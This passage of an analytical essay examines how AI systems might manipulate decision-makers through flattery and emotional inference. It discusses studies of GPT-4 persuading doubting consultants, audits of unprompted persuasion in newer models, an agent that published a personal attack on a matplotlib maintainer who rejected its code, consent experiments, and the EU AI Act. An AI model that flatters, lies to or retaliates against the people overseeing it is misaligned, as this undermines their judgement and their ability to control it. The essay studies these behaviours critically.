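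Overconfident people may also attract flattery. The main results held after controlling for narcissism, for how capable colleagues thought the executive was, and, among the 313 executives with enough data, for earlier overconfidence. Some unmeasured trait could still explain part of the pattern. All the executives ran American companies more than twenty years ago.

Even experienced executives may fail to see through praise, because people recognise flattery more readily when somebody else is the target. Earlier research by Ithai Stern and James Westphal also found that directors disguise flattery, for example by presenting a compliment as a request for advice. One manager told the researchers that he had praised a chief executive for leading a company through a difficult period, without mentioning that the whole industry was recovering. Like the compliment to the finance director about the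 supply shortage, his remark could have been true and still have given the recipient too high an opinion of their own judgement.

It is unclear whether praise from a machine would work as well. Favourable press coverage had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for flattery, perhaps because executives respect their peers' opinions more than those of journalists. A director might treat an AI system's opinion like a peer's or like a journalist's. People examine praise less critically when they have already heard it from others, so a system with access to the company's messages could make its praise more persuasive by repeating compliments a director had already received.

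Flattered executives kept their existing strategies, so praising the six directors' judgement could make them less willing to approve a reorganisation. This fits the experiments in which proud people seemed less open to advice. Flattery would be more useful to a system that had already won approval for a plan and was trying to get the board to continue with it despite poor results.

### Products that sort words and people by emotion

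Marketing companies have built software to choose emotional words. Persado's *Wheel of Emotions*, a guide for the company's customers, sorts the language of advertisements into 15 emotions in five groups, one of which is pride.

| Group | Emotions | Example phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Pride | Achievement, exclusivity, luck | "You've earned this" |
| Trust | Safety, gratitude, intimacy | "You deserve this!" |
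| Joy | Excitement, fascination, gratification | "Good news!" |
| Anticipation | Encouragement, curiosity, challenge | "Guess what's inside" |
| Fear | Attention, urgency, regret | "The clock is ticking" |

Many of these, such as luck and safety, are not emotions in a psychologist's sense. Anger is missing, probably because advertisers seldom want customers to be angry. Concern for status appears as "exclusivity", which Persado defines as telling or hinting to people that they are privileged to receive the message.

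The software divides a message into parts, such as its story, its emotional wording and its call to action, and tests different versions on customers. It scores each emotion by how customers respond and links the scores to types of audience and situation. Unlike an emotion model, it does not have to estimate what any one customer feels. The method requires enough customers to compare one phrase with another, so it would not work on a board of six.

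Persado's guide gives two examples of success. A bank had been advertising balance transfers with urgent phrases such as "limited-time". When it switched to thanking customers for their loyalty, its click rate rose by 133%. An online shop gained 18% during Black Friday by using phrases about achievement. Persado is a vendor and chose these examples itself. Its guide does not give the starting rates, so the 133% increase could be a rise from three clicks per thousand messages to seven.

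Even a perfectly run test of this kind would measure clicks, not emotions. The two phrases in the bank's campaign also give the customer different information, since one mentions a deadline and the other implies an existing relationship. The emotion categories overlap too. "You've earned this" counts as pride and "You deserve this!" counts as trust, though a customer could easily feel the same about both. If one phrase does better, the company learns which words to use but not which feeling made the difference. The same doubt applies to curiosity, the emotion behind Persado's "mystery offer" and the companion apps' promise of one more thing, although the companion-app researchers did ask people how they had felt.

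Zenapse, another marketing company, sells a "Large Emotion Model". Comcast's *The Emotional Algorithm* describes a system that draws on 4.5 billion data points from interactions with 175 million consumers, about 26 per person. A retailer can use it to choose messages for different groups of people who have abandoned an online purchase. One group might be told that a stylist recommends the product, and another that it was made sustainably. Both messages give a reason to buy, so such a system may work partly by finding out which facts each group cares about, regardless of what it detects about their emotions.

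According to Comcast, a large retailer gained 23,600 customers and more than $820,000 in extra online sales from a three-month campaign over the 2023 holiday season, and the share of visitors who bought something rose by 4.6%. If that is a relative increase, as such figures usually are, a shop that had sold to 300 of every 10,000 visitors would now sell to about 314. Comcast does not describe a comparison group, and it is not neutral, since Zenapse took part in its programme for start-ups. Comcast's article also repeats, without naming a source, the claim that people make 95% of purchase decisions subconsciously, which would help to sell any product of this kind.

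Business-to-business sales tools come closer to the case of a manager. Companies such as Crystal and Humantic AI use public data to profile a named buyer and advise a salesperson on how to approach them. The buyer may well be a manager with a budget to approve, and the profile describes one individual instead of a market segment. It would supply the part of an emotion model that changes slowly, such as whether the buyer likes detail or dislikes pressure, but it could not show a recent event that might affect their mood, such as a bad meeting ten minutes earlier.

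Such a profile is useful only if public data reveal what a person is like and fitting a pitch to that person wins more sales. A salesperson who closes a deal after reading one cannot tell whether the deal would have closed anyway. A fair test would give some sellers the right buyer's profile and others a stranger's, without telling them which they had. If both groups sold equally well, any benefit would come from something other than the profile's accuracy, perhaps from the confidence it gives sellers. The experiments on personalisation suggest that tailoring a pitch to personality alone would bring a modest gain at most, and that knowing what the buyer wants would bring a larger one.

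### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

A general-purpose model may flatter people even if it wasn't built to model their pride, status or anger. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by the management researchers Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and others, examines how OpenAI's GPT-4 responded when consultants at Boston Consulting Group doubted its advice. Walsh describes the study for MIT's business school in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies when consultants asked it to justify its answers or pointed out a problem.

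The replies escalated in three stages:

1. GPT-4 restated its recommendation with more statistics and analysis in support of it.
2. If the consultant persisted, it became more emotional. It apologised, used flattering language and gave assurances about its effort and openness, but kept its conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it combined a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant.

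The first stage may be the hardest to resist at work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, reports that large volumes of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their expert judgement. A director with an hour to read the board papers would be in a similar position, and nothing in the AI's reply would look like manipulation.

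GPT-4 used ordinary emotional tactics. It told consultants, "You are correct in your assessment," and wrote about what "we" were doing, as if they were partners. Some of its apologies shifted the blame. In one, it apologised for the confusion and added that the consultant did not seem to have provided any financial data.

The apology to the head of operations came with a changed recommendation, but these did not. A manager can test for this by asking the system what evidence would change its recommendation, then checking whether that evidence does change it.

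Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong, but the education writer Stephen Downes doubts that the exercise had a correct answer. He adds that, as a business student, he might also have defended his approach against an expert's judgement. If the recommendation was reasonable, offering more evidence for it was roughly what a good analyst would do. This does not justify the flattery, which gave the consultants no information about the clothing brands.

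Published accounts disagree about the size of the study. Walsh gives 72 consultants, while Stackpole's Harvard Business Review article, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026), gives 244. The most likely explanation is that 244 people used the model and 72 of them tried to check its answers, though neither Walsh nor Stackpole says so. The total of 4,339 prompts fits this explanation, because it averages about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, which is a lot for one business case.

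If this explanation is correct, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in a way that the researchers counted. That could be a bigger problem than the flattery for a company that relies on human review. When consultants did challenge it, longer arguments had room for more tactics, so some of the apparent escalation could come from length alone.

The study provides better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how it affected the consultants' decisions. Randazzo says that people may accept an output because the model has persuaded them or worn them down, but Walsh does not report how many consultants gave in. The researchers also did not compare GPT-4 with a more neutral model, whereas Sabour and colleagues included such a comparison in their experiment on harmful choices.

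GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old. Nothing suggests that anyone built it to read emotions or told it to win arguments. Lifshitz blames a design that favours "adoption and stickiness", meaning that people start using the product and keep using it. A simpler possibility is that the model learned from human writing that people apologise and say something kind when a customer is annoyed. Either way, a company's system could produce flattery without anyone asking for it, and removing its emotion model would not necessarily stop this.

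### What newer models do unprompted

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined five newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in conversations where the user wants information or advice and has no reason to expect persuasion. The study used 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or correcting the model under test. The tested model had minimal instructions in half the conversations and was told to be as persuasive as possible in the other half. Testing every combination produced 6,000 conversations.

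Another model then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. Of 7,657 replies written without instructions to persuade, all but three contained at least one technique. An appeal to logic appeared in 68.9% of them. Framing, which means presenting facts in a way that favours one conclusion, appeared in 34.3%. In the marketing conversations, the closest to business advice, 78% of replies appealed to logic.

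The claim that models persuade in virtually every reply is less alarming than it sounds, and the mix of techniques is more informative than the total. Appeals to logic were most common, at 82%, in the forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a clear account of why the sky is blue would probably count as one. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that a reply can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive.

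That mixture varied by subject and model. In conversations about mental health, models used encouragement in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall, and compliments were also more common. Claude Sonnet 4 relied more than the others on logic and evidence, while Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used more positive emotion and affirmation. A company that switched its adviser to another model could therefore unintentionally change how much praise its managers received.

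Compliments became 16.4 percentage points more common when the simulated user told a personal story. Managers often tell such stories when they explain a decision, for example by describing how they handled the last reorganisation. An ordinary assistant might compliment the finance director just because she had mentioned the supply shortage.

People on Reddit who answered the same questions used more negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did, and only the human comments contained threats. Compliments were about equally common in the comments and the models' answers. Among 372 popular comments, 63.4% contained at least one persuasion technique and only 22.6% appealed to logic. The comparison is uneven because a chatbot's long answer has room for more techniques than a one-line comment, but length does not explain why people used some techniques more than the models did.

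When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, appeals to logic rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18.4 points. Invitations to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%. A company that rewarded its system for winning approval might see a similar change, with board papers that still looked logical but no longer included questions about what the directors thought was missing from the plan.

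In the audit, the mix of techniques stayed much the same when simulated users argued with a model or corrected it, whereas GPT-4 had turned to apology and flattery with the consultants. Newer models may respond to criticism differently. But the simulated users had no professional judgement to defend, and the audit recorded which techniques appeared, not whether the model stuck to a bad answer. Settling the question would take another study of professionals at work.

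The labels also warrant some caution. Two people who labelled a sample of 53 model replies agreed well overall, but only moderately when each technique was given equal weight, which suggests that the rarer techniques were harder to identify. Flattery and appeals to status are more likely than logic to be among these rarer techniques. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did the final labelling, was also one of the five models studied.

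### The agent that attacked a maintainer

A case from February 2026 is very different from the audit's averages. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three later posts describe what happened after he rejected a change from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up agents on their own computers and leave them running with little supervision.

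The agent had proposed a small change that made one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. The agent looked up his record on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind, including one that gave a speed-up of only 25%. It then published an article accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and posted a link to it under the rejected request. The developer Simon Willison (2026) described the same events the next day.

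Much of the article was about Shambaugh's feelings. It said that the agent's work had threatened him and made him wonder what his own value was if a machine could do it. It accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom" and concluded, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." It also appealed to his pride, using personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this".

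The agent's own summary agrees with Shambaugh's account of the main events. In *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) calls the article a "counterattack" and describes the refusal as "ego and insecurity, not project protection". It lists "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. Its next steps included watching whether Shambaugh would respond or "double down".

This was a crude emotion model. The agent recorded what Shambaugh supposedly felt, how that feeling explained his decision and what to do about it. Its evidence was a short refusal and a list of past work, which reveal little about anyone's state of mind. Almost any reply would also have fit the theory that he felt threatened, because an angry answer would have seemed to confirm it and a calm one could have been read as an attempt to hide the feeling.

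Shambaugh's stated reasons explain the refusal better. He had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer writing up the task than making the change would have taken. The project reserves such tasks for new programmers to learn on, and it requires a human who understands any new code. The agent fairly complained that nobody had reviewed its work on technical grounds. When the maintainers discussed the change, they decided the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having.

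The agent Rathbun treated an objection based on written policy as a sign of fear. If it had accepted the policy as the real reason, it could have looked for a task open to it. A system could make the same mistake with the six-person board's complaint that its plan was "too radical".

It is unclear how far the agent acted alone. Its anonymous operator later came forward and, in a statement that Shambaugh published, denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported the denial and an apology. The operator said that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, and that when the agent reported comments on its work, they usually told it to reply without consulting them. After the attack drew criticism, the operator said, they told the agent to "act more professional".

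Shambaugh found that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This fits an agent running by itself, but the operator could still have sent it instructions. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an AI. These are careful guesses, but they come from the target of the attack, and nobody has published the logs that could be used to check them.

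The agent's personality file helps to explain its tone. The file described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, push back and not let people intimidate it, but also not to be "an asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. A company that gave its planning system a confident, persistent character might write something quite similar.

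The audit and this case are compatible. Poungpeth and colleagues tested models that answered questions, had no goal to pursue and could not act outside the conversation. Rathbun had a goal, a refusal blocking it, a combative description of itself and a website on which to publish. One incident cannot show how often agents in similar conditions would behave this way. A count of techniques might not have marked the article as unusual either, because it also appealed to logic, using the comparison between 36% and 25% to support its claim about Shambaugh's motives.

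The attack did not change Shambaugh's decision, but it persuaded some onlookers. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article instead of to his account or the full discussion. His estimate is informal and covers only people who chose to comment. Onlookers had less information than he did and no responsibility for the code, which probably made them easier to convince. Similarly, a system that had lost a board vote might find shareholders or staff easier to persuade, by telling them that the chairman had voted no to protect his position.

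## Consent: surveys and cases

Scott Shambaugh never agreed to let an AI agent study his motives and publish its conclusions. A company could avoid that complaint by asking its directors for permission before its system estimates their feelings. Their consent would weaken part of the case against manipulation, because directors who knew about an influence and accepted it could not object that it was hidden. But a director who signs a consent form may have agreed to much less than the company supposes.

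### Four separate permissions

A member of the six-person board could consent to four things: talking to an AI, letting it infer her emotions, letting it use those inferences to persuade her, and taking part in an experiment.

Suppose the finance director agrees to ask the system about the plan instead of an analyst. She expects it to remember her questions, but she has no reason to expect it to record that she is proud of predicting last year's supply shortage, because few analysts keep notes on directors' temperaments.

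She might also agree to the notes for a limited purpose, such as letting the system slow down or suggest a break when it notices that she is confused or tired. That doesn't give it permission to use her mood to win her vote, just as a patient who tells a doctor about his fears has not agreed to let the hospital use them to sell him a private room.

She might even accept persuasion that appeals to her feelings, since she knows the system is trying to get its plans approved. She could still object if the company had the system flatter three directors and speak bluntly to the other three to find out which approach won more votes. The company would then be choosing how to treat her partly to learn from the result.

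People can also be in an experiment without giving any of the other permissions, because a company can vary what they see without talking to them or estimating what any of them feels. If a form mentioned only "AI tools that support decisions", the finance director could not tell which of the four permissions she had given.

### When an employee cannot refuse

Consent means little if a person would lose her job for refusing, a problem that data protection law also recognises. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) provides some of the most direct evidence, from interviews of about 90 minutes each with 15 American workers. Six knew that their employers used software to infer their emotions, and the researchers asked the other nine to imagine it. Only one of the six said his employer had asked for consent. He worked in a call centre that analysed video from employees' webcams,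 and he called the request "an all-in-or-nothing sort of situation". Staff felt they had to sign to keep their jobs, and one colleague had to leave over it.

A teacher in the same study described a case closer to persuasion. Software analysed her face and voice during remote lessons. Her employer used the results to tell teachers how to feel about their lesson plans, and warned that it might not rehire those who did not comply. She did not report being asked for permission.

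Economic pressure does not make every agreement worthless. Most people take a job because they need the money, and few conclude that this makes their contracts void. A company can also make emotion inference easier to refuse. It could leave the feature off until a person switches it on, give those who decline the same information in another form, and keep their names from their managers. Staff could negotiate the terms through a union, so nobody would have to refuse alone.

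A director also has more power than a call-centre worker. If the finance director objects, she can ask the board to remove the emotion model. A department manager whose chief executive has just bought the system is in a weaker position, and such managers approve many budgets. The problem may soon affect more of them, since Tech Brew reports that emotional surveillance is reaching more white-collar jobs. Refusal may not achieve much either, because a system that stopped analysing a manager's own messages could still learn about her from what her colleagues wrote.

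### What people tell researchers

*Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, by Roemmich and Andalibi, found that people generally judged emotion inference at work unfavourably even when they imagined having consented to it. The study surveyed a representative sample of 300 American adults, as well as 385 people who belonged to at least one of these groups: people of colour, people with mental illness and people of minority genders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how comfortable they would be if an employer's software inferred their emotions for each of 14 purposes. The instructions told them to assume that they had consented, for instance by signing a form, and that the employer would keep the information indefinitely but not share it.

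People's comfort varied significantly with the purpose, even though most of the purposes sounded helpful. In the representative sample, the most acceptable workplace purpose (inferring whether employees might harm others) and the least acceptable (inferring individual employees' mental health) were about 10 points apart. Differences between people mattered even more, accounting for about 70% of the variation in ratings, so a company that had the agreement of five directors would know little about how a sixth felt.

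The survey also asked people to describe the benefits and risks in their own words. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed 395 of these answers in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*.

| What people wrote about emotion AI at work | Share |
|---|---|
| It would invade their privacy | 50.9% |
| It would make mistakes that employers would believe | 36% |
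| Employers would use it to make unjust decisions, such as firing people | 33.4% |
| It would not benefit them at all | 32% |
| It could help employers notice and support people who were struggling | 30.6% |
| It would give employers more power over them | 19.7% |
| They would change their behaviour to suit it | 7.6% |
| They would refuse it, for example by quitting | 3.5% |

The last figure, about 14 people, counts only participants who raised the possibility of refusing the software without being asked. The others would not necessarily accept it. One full-time employee wrote that any consent would be "largely illusory" because employers already have so much control.

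One of those who said they would change their behaviour planned to "fake a smile" so that her employer would not know her state of mind. This points to a practical problem for designers, because if a director did the same, the system might choose its message to suit a feeling she did not have.

A more recent survey of nearly 600 people in the US also found low comfort with emotion AI. According to UMSI's *Feeling unheard* (2025), a news release from the University of Michigan's School of Information, this was true in all 11 settings, including workplaces, job interviews and health care, where comfort was highest. People minded somewhat less when software detected happiness or surprise, so they would probably be less willing to let an employer's system look for anger. Nazanin Andalibi worked on all four of these American studies, so evidence from other teams is especially useful.

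In *On manipulation by emotional AI*, Bakir and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,068 UK adults about ten uses of emotional AI, including employment, but asked about manipulation only for social media and toys. Some 59% were uncomfortable with the use of deepfakes and automated accounts to promote political and social causes, while 19% were comfortable. For toys that respond to a child's emotions, 63% were concerned about what the toy might say or advise.

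None of these surveys asked workers whether an employer's AI could use their feelings to win their approval for a plan. Most of the American participants imagined an employer monitoring them, whereas the finance director faces a system used to win her vote. She might mind less, because she can say no, or more, because the system would be using her feelings to influence her vote.

Stated attitudes are good evidence of what people object to and which reassurances fail to satisfy them, but weaker evidence of what people would do. Corvite and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to act as they imagine they would, but also note that many workers cannot afford to quit or turn down a job. The researchers' wording also described helpful purposes, which may have made the software sound better than it would seem in practice.

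Even a perfect survey would not settle what a company may do to a particular person. If 90% of directors were happy for a system to flatter them, the company would still need permission from the other 10%.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Facebook relied on a much more general agreement, which users accepted when they opened their accounts. For one week in January 2012, it changed what 689,003 people saw in the News Feed, the page of posts from friends. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions could spread between people through text alone.

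Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. It then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the page, any such post had a fixed chance of being hidden, set between 10% and 90% for each user. For two control groups, the software hid a similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

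| Posts hidden | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The largest change was one word in every thousand, and the effect was at most 0.02 standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. If word use followed a bell curve, a random person shown fewer positive posts would use a smaller share of positive words than a random person in the control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

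People's words also don't always reflect their feelings. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The result is therefore good evidence that Facebook slightly changed what people wrote, but weaker evidence that it changed their moods.

No university ethics board approved Facebook's experiment. Two of the three authors had been at Cornell University, but its review board decided the project fell outside its rules because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The paper describes users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent.

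After publication, critics asked why users had not been able to consent or opt out. The journal then published an expression of concern but did not withdraw the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US government's rules on research with human participants. But he wrote that the company's methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with the principles of informed consent.

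Users had agreed to let Facebook use their data, but few can have taken this as permission to test whether the company could alter their moods. The average effect was tiny, which makes serious harm to most of them unlikely, but they can still object that nobody asked them. Facebook also never estimated what any particular user felt. An emotion model that chose messages for one director would therefore intrude on her more, even if it had no greater effect.

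### Tactics that asking would spoil

Asking permission can make a tactic less effective. Suppose the finance director has a 44% chance of approving a plan on its merits. A compliment raises this to 52% if she does not know why the system chose it, but only to 47% if she does. Asking first would therefore lower the chance of approval by five percentage points if she agreed to the compliment, and by eight if she refused. A system rewarded only for approvals would have a reason not to ask, even if she were willing.

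One answer is to ask for consent earlier and in more general terms. Patients in drug trials agree that they may receive a placebo without being told whether they did. Similarly, before seeing any plan, a board could decide to allow true compliments and forbid appeals to fear. The company would ask for this consent, so the system's incentives would not prevent the request. The board could also let any director withdraw at any time.

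A director who gives general permission for "emotional appeals" while calm may not foresee how one will affect her in a tense meeting. Her right to withdraw is also of little use if she doesn't notice what the system is doing.

A company could instead treat the loss of effect as a warning. A sound argument about demand should be just as convincing after the system explains why it used that argument. If a compliment stops working once the director knows its purpose, it was probably influencing her in a way she would reject. This test can also flag ordinary tact, which sometimes fails when announced. But the company loses very little by dropping a tactful phrase, and keeping a manipulative compliment may leave it with a plan that its board never properly judged.

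### The Zurich comments on Change My View

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, and decided not to ask users for consent. They personalised some comments using traits they had inferred about the person they were replying to, and gave the AI accounts invented identities. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), these included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

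The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", the mark a poster gives to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments, but a poster gives up nothing by awarding one, and it does not show that the change lasted. A director who votes for a plan commits her company's money, so the rate is weak evidence of how often such comments would persuade a board.

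After hearing from the researchers, the forum's moderators told its 3.8 million members about the experiment in April 2025. The researchers said disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. Their summary of the work, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

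The forum's users had given none of the four permissions. They did not know that they were talking to an AI, that researchers had inferred things about some of them, that the comments used those inferences, or that they were in an experiment. People on this forum do ask for arguments against their views, which was the researchers' best defence, but they asked under rules that excluded AI. They had not asked for false testimony either, such as a made-up account of rape, which is not a reason to change one's mind.

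A university ethics committee had reviewed the project, but Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow the committee's recommendations. The university told the technology news site 404 Media that such assessments were not binding. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined the moderators' request to block publication, saying the study offered important insights and the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. It later said the results would remain unpublished.

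Others judged the harm differently. One moderator told The Washington Post that he felt violated (Ho, 2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics" she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought it had damaged the forum, because people might no longer trust that they were arguing with a human. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks.

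Reddit suspended the accounts and made formal legal demands. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she was concerned about reports that researchers had profiled some users. The ethics committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before approving similar experiments.

The researchers could have asked the moderators first. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who approach them in advance. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method avoids experimenting on people without their consent, but it cannot show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

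A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report, drawing on the work of the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that the researchers could instead have asked members whether they would accept deceptive comments for research in general, without revealing when or where these would appear. The reader guessed that most would have said no. If that is right, disclosure was "unfeasible" partly because people would have refused, which is a reason to ask them.

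### Judgement owed to other people

Even if all six directors freely agreed to let the system use their feelings, their consent might not be enough. Each can give up her own claim not to be flattered, but she votes on behalf of other people, and none of them has agreed to let the system make her judge the plan less carefully. Similarly, an employer has good reason to object when a purchasing manager accepts an expensive gift from a supplier, even though the manager consented to it.

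Defenders of emotional persuasion can reply that professionals expect people to lobby them and accept it as part of the job. Ministers meet industry groups, purchasing managers take calls from salespeople, and judges listen to barristers who know how to move an audience. The people they act for know this and appoint them anyway, counting on professional experience and rival advocates to offset the pressure. On this view, shareholders who appoint a board have already accepted that skilled persuaders will try to influence it.

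The reply is convincing for a supplier's AI system that openly tries to sell something. A purchasing manager can discount its enthusiasm and ask a competitor for a quote. The reply is much less convincing for a company's own planning system, because directors may depend on that system for the figures they would use to resist a lobbyist. Often no rival system will present the other side. Few lobbyists have access to years of a director's messages. Shareholders may also accept that outsiders will pressure their board without wanting the company to pay for software that does the same.

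Professionals also accept lobbying on certain terms, such as limits on gifts and a duty to declare whom the lobbyist represents. People on ChangeMyView were unusually open to persuasion, but they had terms too, and many felt wronged when the persuader turned out to be an AI with a false life story. Similarly, a director may be willing to hear a strong case for a plan, but that gives a company little evidence of which methods she would accept.

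The company could instead ask the people the directors answer to. Shareholders could vote on a policy on what the system may infer about directors and how it may use those inferences, and workers could have a say through their representative on the board. Neither vote would bind a director who objected to the system reading her own emotions, so the company would also need her permission. Officials who approve plans on behalf of the public have no shareholders, so the nearest equivalent to a shareholder vote is a law.

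## Laws, developer rules and standards

The European Union's AI Act is one of the most detailed laws on AI systems that influence people. It bans some practices and attaches duties to others. Suppose the company with the six-person board is in the EU and built its planning system itself. Under the Act, the company is the system's provider, because it developed the system and put it into service, and also its deployer, because it uses the system. The company needs to know whether the system may lie to the directors or flatter them, whether it may keep a model of their emotions, and what the company must tell them.

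### The ban on manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, another person or a group. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

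The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret these terms, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean. On the Commission's reading, the lie about a rival firm is a deceptive technique because it presents false information to change what the directors do. Whether it breaks the law then depends on the harm that results. If the board would otherwise have refused the plan, and 200 workers lose their jobs, the harm is large in scale and hard to reverse, which the Commission lists as two signs that harm is significant. If the plan only moves the printing budget to another supplier, the same lie probably falls outside the ban.

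Because the Act counts harm to other people, it fits the manipulation of a board better than a test that considers only the interests of the person influenced. It may apply even when the plan is profitable. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that steers people to quit smoking, and treats their temporary discomfort as insignificant because the health benefits outweigh it. In that example, the people who feel the discomfort also get the benefits, whereas workers who lose their jobs gain nothing from higher profits. A company therefore could not easily use the same reasoning to excuse the lie.

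The compliment is harder to bring under the ban. The Commission counts messages tailored to someone's personal data as a possible manipulative technique. It also includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which the definition of manipulation as hidden influence leaves out. Even a true compliment might be covered, since EU courts have held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. But a minor influence is not enough. One compliment about a supply shortage is unlikely to impair an experienced director's judgement "appreciably", though months of praise timed to coincide with votes might.

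A regulator would only have to show that praise was likely to determine a decision-maker's vote, not that it did. That judgement would rest partly on existing scientific knowledge, so experiments like the one by Sabour and colleagues could serve as evidence. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond, but the European Commission allows them to consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised, as it would be with an emotion model.

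The ban can apply even if no one intended the manipulation, for example when a system learned to flatter in training because flattery earned better ratings. A provider has some protection if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable steps to prevent serious harm. This is close to the philosophical view that designers are responsible when they take too little care.

Appeals to emotion remain lawful if the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to decide for themselves. The European Commission describes a system as persuasive if it analyses customers' feelings with their knowledge to give them better support, but as manipulative if it secretly detects when they are most likely to accept a higher price and makes its offer then. A planning system that waited for the finance director to be in a good mood before asking for money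 would resemble the manipulative system. Even so, the ban would apply only if significant harm was likely, so most process harm stays lawful under this article.

### Pride is not a protected vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. It does not cover pride, anger or fear of losing status. The European Commission also excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone can experience them, so a system could exploit a manager's resentment at missing a promotion without breaking this rule.

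Some managers would still qualify, because the Commission accepts that being deeply in debt, even temporarily, can count as a specific economic situation. If a system learned that a manager was struggling with debt and kept reminding her that her bonus depended on the plan, it could be exploiting a protected vulnerability, provided serious harm was likely. Unlike under the general ban, the regulator would not need to show that the reminders impaired her ability to make an informed decision. A system that exploited an elderly director's reduced cognitive capacity could break the same rule.

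### A voice, a face or an email

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so it appears at first to forbid the emotion model altogether. It has no exception for consent, so the directors could not waive it. The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces and people who are not employees, which would cover an outside director on a video call. The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that monitors a team's emotional tone from voices and faces on video calls, even to prevent conflict.

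But the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about people's physical or behavioural characteristics. On its reading, the planning system may use the finance director's words, "We have been through these numbers three times," to infer that she is angry, but it may not use the way she types them.

| What the system analyses to infer emotion | Does the workplace ban cover it? |
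|---|---|
| A director's face or voice | Yes |
| The rhythm of her typing | Yes |
| The words in her emails and chat messages | No, on the Commission's reading |
| A transcript of what she said | Probably not, if it uses only the words |

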